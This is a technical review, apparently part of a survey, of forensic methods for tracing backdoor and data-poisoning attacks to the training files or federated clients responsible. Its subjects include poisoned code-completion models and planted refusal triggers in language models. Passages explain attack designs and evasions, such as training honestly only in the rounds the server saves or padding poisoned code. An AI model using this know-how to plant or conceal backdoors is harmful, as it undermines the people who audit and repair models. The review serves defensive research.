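CodeTracer's developers ran eight attacks for each flaw, with 80,000 clean files in every training set. Seven of the attacks add 20 poisoned files, a poisoning rate of 0.025%, and the eighth, TrojanPuzzle, adds 140. To simulate user reports, the developers prompted the backdoored models to produce 100 malicious completions. They averaged the results over ten runs.

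They report the share of poisoned files missed and the share of clean files flagged. The table shows these converted into recall and precision for the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files. The last column gives an estimate of how many of the 80,000 clean files contain the flaw in its plain form, based on Yan and colleagues' count in 432,243 files from the same collection.

| Flaw | Recall | Clean files flagged | Precision | Clean files with the flaw |
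|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe template | 97–100% | 26–51 | 28–43% | about 2 |
| Unchecked certificate | 99–100% | 25–72 | 22–44% | about 87 |
| Server open to every network | 98–100% | 32–69 | 22–38% | about 4 |

Recall is excellent, but in all these tests more than half of the flagged files are clean. The measures the developers chose don't show this. The developers report a false-positive rate of 0.00, since 40 wrongly flagged files out of 80,000 clean ones is only 0.05%, and an accuracy above 99.9%. A method that flagged nothing would be slightly more accurate, because it would get 80,000 of 80,020 files right.

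Precision is higher against TrojanPuzzle, at 72–83% across the three flaws, mainly because there is seven times as much poison to find. Two of the three precision figures are uncertain because the published results are inconsistent. The published accuracy implies 112 errors for the certificate flaw and 168 for the server flaw, while the other published figures imply about 44 and 31.

Only about two clean files should contain the flaw in its plain form, so most of the false positives in the template tests can't be clean files that happen to contain it. The language model probably also accepts code that merely resembles the fingerprint. For the server flaw, the definition may explain some of the false positives. Yan and colleagues counted only servers that use the address 0.0.0.0, but leaving the address empty can be just as unsafe, and a language model comparing behavior could reasonably flag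 both.

With the certificate flaw, the innocent copies alone could outnumber the 20 poisoned files four to one. Flawed code is common in general. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a security scanner on 113,811 ordinary Python functions. It flagged about 6% of them, though some of those were false alarms.

### Comparison with other methods

The clustering and unlearning method by Shan and colleagues missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files and flagged 68 to 330 clean ones. The CodeTracer paper attributes this to poisoned code not forming a separate cluster. The other nine methods in the main comparison did worse in most tests, but most of them were built for other tasks, such as finding which retrieved document caused a chatbot's wrong answer or which AI agent in a team made a mistake.

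One of them also has a language model examine the files one at a time, with a description of the case but no fingerprint, and it missed 39–100% of the poisoned files. When the developers removed the fingerprint from CodeTracer, the system missed 31–51% of the poisoned files in the template tests. Replacing the language model's judgment with k-means clustering of the similarity scores raised the miss rate to 40–85%, so both parts matter.

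The ten methods leave out two useful comparisons. One is an influence score like TracIn, which did well on science questions when it measured only the wrong answer. The other is a plain search for the comment line that serves as the trigger. That search might do as well as CodeTracer in the standard tests, so the tests with code triggers are stronger evidence that the fingerprint is needed.

CodeTracer takes 47 seconds and costs $0.33 per reported completion. The other methods take 39 to 129 seconds and cost about the same.

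### Harder conditions

The developers ran most of their further tests on the template flaw.

| Condition | Recall |
|---|---|
| The trigger is a line of code | 97–100% |
| 8 million clean files | 98–100% |
| Unrelated code added to the report | 97–100% |
| The flaw is split across several functions | 98% |
| Irrelevant code added to the poisoned functions | 95% |
| Comments telling the language model to skip the unsafe code | 98% |

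In the split version, one function creates a template, another renders it, and a third combines them, so each looks harmless alone. The best of the other methods missed 41% of the poisoned files in that test. CodeTracer's recall stayed at 96% or higher when each of five other language models replaced GPT-4.1.

The test with 8 million files is less demanding than it sounds. At the rate Yan and colleagues found, that many files would contain about 185 innocent copies of the template flaw, few enough to fit in a list of 500 along with the poisoned files. They would also contain about 8,700 innocent copies of the certificate flaw, which could push the poisoned files off the list before the language model read them. The developers didn't report this test for the certificate flaw.

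The result for irrelevant code is hard to explain. The attack puts the padding inside the unsafe function, where it changes the vector, so it isn't enough to argue, as the developers do, that padding can't hide the function because CodeTracer scores each function separately. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) tested 14 models that turn code into vectors and found that adding code with no effect and reorganizing code into different functions were among the changes that moved the vectors most. Perhaps the padding was too light, or so few clean files resemble the unsafe code that a poisoned file can lose much of its similarity and still rank in the top 500. An attacker who padded more heavily, or chose a flaw that is common in clean code, might hide the poisoned files better.

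### The same behavior is weaker evidence than a cause

CodeTracer attributes a completion by shared meaning rather than measured influence, and the two can point to different training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) looked for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. To measure a passage's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and checked how much the probability of the fact rose. A standard text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but passages chosen by a gradient method raised the probability more, even though some of them only mentioned similar names or relationships. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the model narrowed as models grew.

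Paulo and colleagues found a similar result with a dataset of half good and half bad advice. A classifier based on content separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions. But filtering the data by influence was better at changing how misaligned the retrained model was.

CodeTracer never examines the model, so it would flag the same files if the reported completion came from a model trained on clean data, or if someone had made the completion up. Its developers acknowledge the risk of fabricated reports and suggest that a person review them, but that wouldn't help with a genuine completion from a clean model. An assistant could learn to skip certificate checks from the 87 or so unpoisoned files that skip them, and CodeTracer would then flag some of those files even though nobody had attacked the model. All the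 reported tests start from backdoored models, so they don't show how often this would happen.

CodeTracer can also miss files that contributed. The attacks use pairs of files, one with the unsafe call and the trigger and one with the original safe code. The safe file presumably helps the model learn to write the unsafe call only when the trigger is present. A search for unsafe behavior will probably not flag the safe file, even if the attacker supplied it.

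CodeTracer's developers provide some evidence that the traced files caused the malicious completions. Removing those files lowered the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. In one template test, removing the files found by Shan and colleagues' method lowered it only from 65% to 20%, although that method had found 83% of the poison. CodeTracer's flagged files therefore include nearly everything the backdoor needs, but this doesn't show that each flagged file mattered. If the developers also removed the clean files that CodeTracer flagged, the test can't separate the effect of removing those files from that of removing the poison.

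The developers ran a further test to address the problem directly. They planted four versions of the template backdoor in one training set, used only one to produce the completion, and counted only that version's files as correct. They report a recall of 98–99% and a false-positive rate of 0.00, and conclude that CodeTracer finds the true source. But the other three versions add only about 60 files if each has the usual 20, and the false-positive rate would still round to 0.00 if CodeTracer flagged all of them. It probably flagged at least some, since the fingerprint is designed to match different versions of the same flaw.

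Retraining could settle this. With one of the experimental datasets, the developers could fine-tune the model again without the clean files that CodeTracer flagged, or without each of the four backdoors in turn, and check whether the original trigger still produced the unsafe completion. In a real case, the investigator doesn't know which files are clean, but could group the flagged files by contributor or by unusual lines they share with the prompt, then retrain without one group at a time. A few remaining poisoned files can keep a backdoor partly working, so it would also help to remove all the flagged files, put back one group, and see whether the unsafe completion returns.

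## Tracing the error to a contributor when training is shared

The searches described so far need the training samples in one place. In *federated learning*, the samples stay with the participants, or *clients*, which may be hospitals, companies or phone owners. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back an *update*, the resulting change in the parameters. The server then adds the average of the updates to the model. An investigator at the server has only the updates the server saved, so they search for a responsible client instead of a poisoned sample.

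### Dividing the error among the clients

Jia and colleagues built FLForensics for this search. It estimates how much each client's updates lowered the loss on the observed error $(x_a, y_a)$. Let $L(\theta_t)$ be that loss for the shared model at the start of round $t$. In a successful attack, it starts high and falls as the model learns the wrong answer. Over one short step, the loss changes by roughly its slope times the step (a first-order Taylor expansion), so over the whole of training

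$$L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_R)\;\approx\;-\sum_{t}\nabla L(\theta_t)^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Each step is the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the average of the clients' updates. FLForensics treats client $i$'s update $g_{i,t}$ as if it were the whole step, which gives the client an influence score of

$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)^{\top}g_{i,t}.$$

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. This is TracIn with a client's update in place of a sample's gradient. If the server saved every round and every client took part, the average of the scores would equal the estimated fall in loss. In the experiments, the server saves one round in ten and rescales every update to length 1. The average then no longer equals the estimated fall, but the rescaling prevents a client from changing its score by making its updates larger or smaller.

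### Why an honest client can look guilty

Suppose three bus companies train a shared road-sign classifier, and it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed-limit sign. An attacker controls company A. Company B is honest but drives mostly on highways, so its pictures contain many speed-limit signs. Its updates make the model more likely to answer "speed limit" for any picture, including the one with the yellow square, so B also gets a high score.

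Some methods count a client like B as responsible by design. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) defines the clients most responsible for a prediction as those whose data contains the predicted label. It splits the activity of the shared model's neurons into the parts that come from each client's weights, and its top-ranked client fits this definition about 99% of the time when the prediction is correct. The definition is useful for rewarding a hospital whose data helped with a diagnosis, but in a poisoning case it would implicate B. *TraceFL* also found the faulty client about 99% of the time when one client in ten had deliberately wrong labels, but these tests had only one faulty client.

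FLForensics separates A from B with a second score, $s'_i$, which the server computes in the same way for an unrelated input with the same label $y_a$. By default this input is random noise, since the server may not have a real picture of a speed-limit sign. B's updates push noise towards "speed limit" as well, while A's mostly affect pictures with the square.

Suppose a model has two weights. One raises the "speed limit" score only when the square is present, and the other raises it for every picture. The learning rate is 1, and the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 50% for both the misclassified picture and the noise. The loss on each input then falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit increase in any weight that affects its score. Both weights affect the score of the misclassified picture, but only the second affects the score of the noise.

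| Company | Change in square weight | Change in general weight | $s$ | $s'$ | $s'/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, malicious | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| B, honest, many speed-limit signs | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| C, honest, few speed-limit signs | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

The first score clears C but barely separates A from B. The ratio separates them easily.

### From scores to accusations

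With many clients, FLForensics plots each one as a point $(s_i, s'_i)$ and groups the points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without being given their number in advance. Before clustering, it divides each score by its range across the clients so that the score with the larger range doesn't dominate the distances. It treats clusters with a positive average $s$ as suspect. It then divides the total of $s'$ over all suspect clusters by the total of $s$ to get a threshold, and flags as malicious every suspect cluster whose own ratio is no higher than this threshold.

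If A and B stand for two clusters of equal size, the threshold is $0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. A is below it and B is above it.

This threshold is a weighted average of the suspect clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. FLForensics will therefore flag someone even if the error was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check that treats the error as ordinary if $s$ and $s'$ are within a factor of five of each other in every suspect cluster. The check correctly identified 48 of 50 planted errors and 49 of 50 ordinary ones.

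Setting the threshold at the average can also miss a malicious cluster. If the only suspects are two malicious clusters with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, the threshold lies between them and the second cluster is missed. The threshold rises above both only when the suspects include an honest cluster like B.

HDBSCAN also leaves some clients outside every cluster, and FLForensics compares the ratio for each of these clients with the threshold. The published rule doesn't require the client's first score to be positive. FLForensics would therefore flag an honest outlier with $s=-0.1$ and $s'=0.2$ as malicious, because its ratio is −2, even though its updates worked against the error.

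### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove that malicious clients and label-rich honest ones score at least as high on the observed error as label-poor honest ones. They also prove that $s'-s$ is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. The proofs need several assumptions:

- Every client takes part in every saved round.
- The unrelated input is a real one with the target label, not noise.
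- The loss changes in a straight line over the length of one client's update.
- In every saved round, a malicious client's update leaves the loss on the observed error no higher than an honest client's would, and the loss on the unrelated input no lower.
- A label-rich honest client's update leaves the loss on the observed error no higher than a label-poor one's.

The last two assumptions are very close to the conclusions. Once the loss is linear, a lower loss after an update is the same as a higher score for that round, and adding up the rounds completes the proof. The theorems therefore explain why the scores separate the clients when an attack behaves as assumed, but only experiments can show whether real attacks do. The theorems also don't cover the clustering or the threshold.

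### Results with uneven data

The experiments use four image datasets and one of tweets. Each has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except ImageNet-Fruits, a set of fruit photographs, which has 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. Jia and colleagues deliberately divided the image data unevenly among clients. On CIFAR-10, ten clients together hold half of the pictures in the target class. That class makes up about half of each of these clients' pictures, compared with 6% for the other clients.

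They tested three attacks:

- *Scaling* adds relabeled copies of the client's own samples with a trigger. The attacker can also multiply the update, but the default factor is 1, which makes this an ordinary dirty-label attack.
- *ALIE* uses the same poisoned samples but computes the malicious updates by solving an optimization problem.
- *Edge* has no trigger. It adds unusual inputs with the wrong label, such as unripe bananas labeled as cucumbers.

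Screening during training often failed here. Under the ALIE attack, a detector that looks for clients with inconsistent updates flagged all 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The table compares FLForensics with a version that uses only the first score, with Shan and colleagues' clustering system, and with GAS (Hammoudeh and Lowd's variant of TracIn that compares only gradient directions). The last two had access to the clients' raw data, which a real server would not have. Each cell gives the number of honest clients accused, then the number of malicious clients missed, both summed over the three attacks.

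| Dataset | FLForensics | First score only | Clustering system | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 2 | 29 / 0 | 38 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 24 / 36 |
| MNIST | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 44 / 0 | 69 / 38 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 26 / 2 | 9 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 1 / 1 | 13 / 4 | 18 / 4 | 27 / 20 |

Overall, about 98% of the clients that FLForensics flagged were malicious, compared with 71% for the first score alone, 64% for the clustering system and 52% for GAS.

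The first score's false positives fit the label-rich explanation well. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 9 or 10 honest clients under each attack, and the label-rich group has 10 members. On ImageNet-Fruits, it flagged 4 or 5, and the group has 4. The honest clients it flagged are presumably mostly the label-rich ones.

Each test starts from one randomly chosen error, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences of one or two clients mean little. FLForensics also worked with more attackers, missing 2 of 40 when 40% of the clients were malicious. When the data was spread even more unevenly across clients, it missed 3 of 20 malicious clients. In a single clean-label test, attackers gave cat pictures the features of dogs. FLForensics found all the attackers but wrongly flagged 5 of the 80 honest clients.

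### Attackers who hold back

A malicious client can train honestly in some rounds to lower the score FLForensics gives it. When the 20 malicious clients attacked in each round with a probability of 50%, FLForensics missed 2 of them, and the attack still worked 55% of the time. When the probability was 20%, it missed 7, but the attack worked only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades the method loses most of the attack's effectiveness.

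The paper's other timing test is less convincing. The malicious clients attacked every second, fifth or tenth round, and FLForensics found all of them in each case. But the server saves updates from every tenth round, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10. If both schedules count from the same round, every saved round was also an attack round. The paper doesn't test a more dangerous attacker, who learns the schedule and behaves honestly only in the saved rounds. This attacker could still attack in nine rounds out of ten, and the saved updates would contain no direct trace of the attack. An operator could make this evasion harder by choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

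Saved updates also create a privacy risk, because someone who breaks into the server after training could get records that would otherwise no longer exist.

### The same confusion in an ordinary training set

Label-rich contributors are a problem for traceback even when all the data is in one place. Jia and colleagues took a subset of 20,431 CIFAR-10 images with very uneven class sizes, planted a trigger in 10% of them, and made one of the larger classes the target. They then applied FLForensics to individual samples, treating each sample as a "client" and using its gradient in place of a client's update. The precision figures below are calculated from their error rates.

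| Method | Clean samples flagged | Poisoned samples missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering system | 18.9% | 0% | about 37% |
| GAS | 19.1% | 0% | about 37% |
| First score only | 19.4% | 0% | about 36% |
| Both scores, noise as second input | 0.8% | 0.5% | about 93% |
| Both scores, real picture as second input | 0.2% | 0% | about 98% |

Shan and colleagues measured a precision of 99.5% for the clustering system on the balanced CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate. The two tests differ in more than class balance, and Jia and colleagues report no balanced run. Still, three quite different methods flagged nearly the same share of clean samples, and adding the second score removed almost all of these false positives, which suggests that all three were flagging clean pictures of the target class. Real datasets are rarely balanced, so the near-perfect precision reported on CIFAR-10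 and ImageNet may not hold for them.

Uneven classes can also mislead defenses during training. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on clients that swap labels, considers judging clients by the shared model's accuracy on their data. An honest client then looks bad if it holds more than its share of the hard classes. If the model is right on 95% of easy pictures and 60% of hard ones, its accuracy is 67% for a client whose pictures are 80% hard and about 78% for a client with an even mix.

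### When not even the updates are visible

Hospitals and banks may be unwilling to show a server their updates. In private collaborative learning, each data owner splits every number into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers. The number 7 might become 52 and −45, and neither piece alone reveals the 7. The servers then train the model together on the pieces using a cryptographic protocol called secure multi-party computation.

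UTrace, which Rose and colleagues published in September 2024, performs traceback inside such a protocol. The investigator learns only a ranking of the data owners and, optionally, a list of those above a threshold. The scores of individual samples stay hidden because they could reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. The training records also stay split into pieces, and the owners can delete their data once training ends.

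UTrace first gives every sample a GAS score. An owner's score is the average score of their $k$ highest-scoring samples. Averaging over all of an owner's samples would hide a small amount of poison. If 50 of an owner's 5,000 pictures are poisoned and score 0.8, while the rest score 0, the overall average is 0.008, but the average of the top 32 is 0.8.

To save space, UTrace uses only the gradients of the last layer or two and multiplies them by a random matrix that shrinks each gradient to 64 numbers. On average, this preserves the products between gradients. With 50 checkpoints, the gradients for all of CIFAR-10 would take about 640 MB at 4 bytes per number, before the servers split them into pieces.

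When several owners hold copies of the poison, unlearning one owner's data has less effect, but GAS scores don't shrink, because a sample's score at a given checkpoint depends only on the sample, the error and the model. Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with a method that unlearns one owner's data at a time, from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* by Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues. The table shows the share of guilty owners each method found among ten owners on CIFAR-10, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of innocent owners.

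| Attack | UTrace, one guilty | UTrace, four guilty | Unlearning, one guilty | Unlearning, four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (dirty-label) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Subpopulation (dirty-label, no trigger) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label, no trigger) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

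The subpopulation attack mislabels a narrow group of similar pictures. Unlearning identified every owner of poisoned data in the plain BadNets tests, but it also wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the other owners, far above the intended rate. UTrace never wrongly flagged more than 0.2%.

Both methods are weak on the two clean-label image attacks, although UTrace's ranking is much better than its list of accused owners. With four guilty owners under Witches' Brew, the top-ranked owner was guilty every time, yet no score crossed the threshold. An investigator can use the ranking to decide whom to examine first, but not as grounds for an accusation. UTrace did much better against a clean-label backdoor in malware files, where it found 98.4% of the guilty owners, compared with 5.9% for unlearning.

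The results depend heavily on the choice of $k$. With four guilty owners and BadNets, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 cut the share of guilty owners found from nearly 100% to under 40%. Rose and colleagues explain that a large $k$ lets clean samples into the average, but the attack uses 2,500 poisoned pictures, about 625 per guilty owner, so the top 64 should still be almost entirely poisoned. For the subpopulation attack with four guilty owners, a $k$ of 256 worked best, so an investigator who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose $k$.

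Rose and colleagues also divided the classes almost evenly among the owners. UTrace relies on GAS scores and has no second score to correct for labels, so an honest owner with many samples of the target class may well rank among the top suspects. Its low rate of false accusations has been shown only for owners with similar data.

### What private traceback costs

The cryptography makes the computation slow. On CIFAR-10, preparing the gradients takes 374 hours, about 16 days, if the servers can be trusted to follow the protocol. Protecting against servers that cheat raises this to 1,372 hours, or 57 days. Unlearning takes about twice as long in both cases. This work happens once, and every later investigation can reuse it.

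UTrace then takes under 50 seconds to trace one error with trusted servers on a local network, or three to four minutes with protection against cheating. Over a simulated long-distance connection, it takes about 1.8 and 6.2 hours, respectively. Unlearning is faster at this stage, taking 27 seconds locally with protection against cheating, because it needs only one prediction per owner, while UTrace needs a gradient at every checkpoint. Division is especially slow on split numbers, so UTrace first uses plain multiplication to pick 512 promising samples per owner and computes exact scores only for those. On film reviews, this shortcut failed to pick out the relevant poisoned samples, so Rose and colleagues had to score every sample.

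### Extending the search to language models

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces generated text to a client by comparing the clients' own models after a training round. For each token the shared model writes, the method replaces a late layer's weights with one client's and measures how much the resulting activations favor that token. It adds up these scores over several layers and all the tokens in the response, then attributes the response to the client with the highest total.

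In a test with six clients, two of whom had planted a trigger that produces a fixed refusal, the method ranked a guilty client first 98.6% of the time on average. The models had between 270 million and 1 billion parameters. In a larger test with 55 clients, 25 of them guilty, it did so 92% of the time for one model and 95% for another. A random guess would have picked a guilty client 33% of the time in the smaller test and 45% in the larger one. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the 25 guilty clients an investigator would have found.

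The planted refusal was unusual in this data, so the guilty clients stand out. An honest client whose data contains many ordinary refusals would be in the same position as the highway bus company, and *ProToken* has no second score to tell that client apart from an attacker.

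## Checking that poisoning was the cause and that the right samples were found

Most of these methods produce suspects whether or not there was an attack. A ranking always has samples at the top, and both FLForensics and the k-means variant that skips unlearning flag something even after an ordinary mistake. An investigator therefore has to check separately that the error came from poisoning and that the flagged samples caused it.

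### Telling poisoning from other errors

A classifier can misread a stop sign even if no one poisoned its training data. The photograph may be blurred, or someone may have altered it in an evasion attack. Shan and colleagues use the first round of their clustering search to recognize both cases. If unlearning each of the first two clusters raises the loss on the error, the system can't rule out either cluster as a source, so it concludes that poisoning was not the cause and stops.

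A behavior planted by poisoning should persist after the system unlearns a clean cluster. An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends instead on the exact position of the boundary between classes, which all of the training data helped to set. Unlearning any large part of the data moves that boundary, so the error should change whichever cluster the system unlearns.

This argument has a gap because it implies that the loss will change, while the system clears a cluster unless the loss rises. If unlearning one cluster made the model more confident in an ordinary mistake, the system would clear that cluster and go on to flag innocent samples. Only an experiment can show how often that happens.

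Shan and colleagues tested whether their system could rule out poisoning when something else caused the error. For each of their five datasets, they used 100 ordinary errors and 100 manipulated inputs from each of four evasion attacks. Two of the attacks (PGD and CW) require access to the model's internals, and the other two (Boundary and HSJA) require only its answers. The system correctly ruled out poisoning in all 2,500 cases.

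Finding no false alarms among 500 ordinary errors is a strong result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy gets about 700 of the 10,000 standard test pictures wrong, and at a 0.6% false-alarm rate, about four of those errors would start a false investigation. Ordinary errors usually far outnumber attacks, so it makes sense to run the test only on errors that look suspicious for some other reason.

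The system can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack because both clusters contain poison. Shan and colleagues' main experiments suggest this was rare. A dismissed attack has a recall of zero, so an average recall of 98.9% for the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10 means the system dismissed at most 1.1% of the errors this attack caused. But the clusters separated well in these experiments.

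The trial leaves several situations untested:

- The model contains a backdoor, but the error is an ordinary one on an input without the trigger. Shan and colleagues don't report whether the models in the trial were poisoned.
- A careless labeler, with no bad intent, gave hundreds of similar pictures the wrong label. The test looks for a responsible group of samples, so it would probably treat this as poisoning.
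- An attacker designs an input so that the search blames an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They expect it to be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data, and they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

They leave a full study of non-poisoning errors to others, and much of the later work starts after this step. For example, the federated-learning studies that *Beware What You Autocomplete* reviews typically begin once someone has detected a misclassified target. FLForensics is an exception because it includes a preliminary check.

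### When many outputs look suspicious

An operator may have a few hundred strange outputs and not know which of them, if any, an attacker intended. Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FIT, a framework for identifying the targets of training-set attacks, for this situation.

An attacker who can add only a few samples needs each of them to strongly influence the target. An ordinary output gets weak support from many training samples and strong support from very few. The target of an attack should therefore have unusually many highly influential samples, which give the distribution of its influence scores a heavy upper tail.

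FIT measures the tail in three steps:

1. For each output, compute the influence score $v_i$ of every training sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd use GAS, their variant of TracIn.
2. Convert each score into an anomaly score, $\sigma_i = (v_i - \text{median})/Q$, where $Q$ measures how widely the scores spread.
3. Take the $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score as the output's tail score, and rank the outputs by it.

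FIT computes $Q$ by taking the distance between every pair of influence scores, finding the value that about a quarter of these distances fall below, and multiplying it by 2.2219. For scores that follow a bell curve, $Q$ equals the standard deviation. Unlike the standard deviation, it changes little when some scores are extreme.

Suppose 950 clean samples have scores that follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 poisoned samples each score 10. The poisoned samples raise the overall mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4, so they lie only 4 standard deviations above the mean. The median stays near 0 and $Q$ near 1.1, which gives the poisoned samples an anomaly score of about 9.

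The cutoff $\kappa$ prevents one or two influential samples from making an ordinary output look like a target. With $\kappa = 10$, an output with nine samples above 8 and all others below 3 gets a tail score below 3. A tenth sample above 8 would raise the score above 8. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that when there are several classes, FIT generally works better if it computes the median and $Q$ only from training samples with the predicted label and compares only outputs with the same prediction.

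They tested FIT on four attacks:

- The *speech backdoor* uses a burst of white noise at the start of a recording, which makes the model hear a spoken digit as the next one up.
- The *image backdoor* uses one changed pixel, four changed pixels or a faint noise pattern. The model has only two classes to choose from.
- The *text attack* makes a sentiment classifier misjudge one particular short film review.
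- The *clean-label image attack* targets one unaltered picture in much the same way as Bullseye Polytope.

The AUPRC in the table measures how well FIT ranks the targets above other outputs. GAS-L is a version of GAS that rescales each layer's gradient separately. The values are averages over the versions of each attack.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Targets / other outputs | GAS | GAS-L | Random ranking |
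|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | about 25 | 10 / 220 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 35 / 250 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Text attack | 50 | 1 / 125 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Clean-label image attack | 50 | 1 / 450 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

When there is only one target, AUPRC is 1 divided by the target's rank, so a target ranked second scores 0.5. An average of 0.83 therefore means that FIT with GAS ranked the clean-label attack's target first in at least 65% of trials. That is very good for a search through 451 outputs, although GAS-L did much worse.

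FIT produces a ranking but no threshold for declaring an attack, and every test contained at least one real target. The results show that FIT can find a target when one exists, but not how an operator could tell that there is none. To tell, the operator would need tail scores from outputs known to be ordinary, because typical scores vary with the model and the dataset.

The search is also slow because it requires calculating the influence of every training sample on every output. For the text attack, the full calculation took about two and a half hours per output on an old Nvidia K80 card, or 13 days for all 126. Hammoudeh and Lowd shortened this by first ranking the outputs roughly with very few checkpoints, then running the full calculation only on a small top-ranked share, such as 10%.

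### Where the tail test fails

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three conditions under which FIT may miss an attack:

- There are too few poisoned samples relative to $\kappa$.
- Poison makes up a large share of the training data, such as 10%, so poisoned samples are too common to count as outliers.
- The poisoned samples appear no more influential on the target than clean ones.

Having too few samples is mainly a risk when the target is easy to influence. The exact cutoff, $\kappa$, mattered little in most of the tests. On the text attack, the AUPRC of GAS varied by only 2.1% as $\kappa$ went from 1 to 25. But Hammoudeh and Lowd used $\kappa = 2$ for the clean-label attack, and they lowered $\kappa$ in the speech test to match when they reduced the poison to as few as six recordings. An investigator can't do the same, because they don't know how many poisoned samples there are.

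The limit near 10% matters because Shan and colleagues' standard dirty-label tests used that poisoning rate, and on CIFAR-10 the poison made up about half of the attacker's class. The median and $Q$ become unreliable when half the data is abnormal, so if FIT computes them from that class alone, the poison may look normal. The ranking of samples is probably less affected, since at a poisoning rate of 5%, GAS still ranked the poisoned samples in the image backdoor almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.98.

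To test the third condition, Hammoudeh and Lowd built a clean-label attack designed to keep its own GAS scores low. The AUPRC for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 64.3% to 63.1%. When they made low scores a higher priority, the attack success rate fell to 4.8%. This suggests that poison can't easily be both effective and hard to detect. However, their graphics cards only had enough memory for 40 poisoned samples and four checkpoints, and an attacker with better hardware might find a better compromise.

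In a simpler evasion tested on the image backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on the 150 pictures that look least influential in a copy of the model. GAS's AUPRC for finding the poisoned samples fell from 0.997 to between 0.925 and 0.940. The attacker in this test knew the model's random starting parameters, which a real attacker normally wouldn't.

### Removing the samples and retraining

Once a method has picked out some samples, the most direct test is to retrain the model without them. Hammoudeh and Lowd turn this into a loop:

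1. Compute the anomaly score of every training sample for the observed error.
2. Remove the samples whose score is at or above a cutoff, which starts between 2 and 4 depending on the attack.
3. Retrain the model from its original starting parameters.
4. If the model still gives the wrong answer, compute the scores again and repeat, gradually lowering the cutoff. Otherwise, stop.

A ranking puts the most suspicious samples first but doesn't show where the poison ends, so a screening method has to choose a cutoff in advance. Removing too few samples leaves enough poison for the attack to work, and removing too many discards clean data. An investigator who has observed an error can instead keep removing samples until the error disappears.

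The table shows what the loop removed when it used GAS. The percentages are Hammoudeh and Lowd's averages. The counts and precision are approximate because they are derived from those rounded averages.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Poisoned / clean samples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 25 / 2 | 92% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 131 / 49 | 73% |
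| Text attack | 99.6% | 0.02% | 50 / 13 | 79% |
| Clean-label image attack | 65.1% | 0.02% | 33 / 5 | 87% |

These results are excellent for a company that wants to repair its model. The loop removed so little clean data that average accuracy on clean test data never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. The results are less good for traceback, because about one in four pictures removed in the image backdoor attack was not poisoned, and a third of the poison in the clean-label attack was still in the training set when the loop stopped.

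The derived figures have some uncertainty beyond rounding. For the image models, Hammoudeh and Lowd held back a sixth of the data for validation, so the number of clean images removed may be lower. But their results for individual versions of the attacks average 0.61% of clean data removed for the image backdoor and 0.03% for the text attack, both higher than the summary figures. With those averages, precision would be about 69% for both attacks.

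Results also varied widely around these averages. For the review "do not see this film", the loop removed all 50 poisoned samples along with about 114 clean ones, a precision of 30%. For another of the eight reviews, it removed all the poisoned samples and no clean ones. In the worst version of the image backdoor, where a noise pattern made the model classify planes as birds, more than half of the removed pictures were clean.

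### The error always disappears in the end

In these experiments, every attack had a 0% success rate on the chosen input after the loop. The loop stops only when the model no longer gives the wrong answer, so this result, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call tautological, doesn't show whether the loop removed the right samples.

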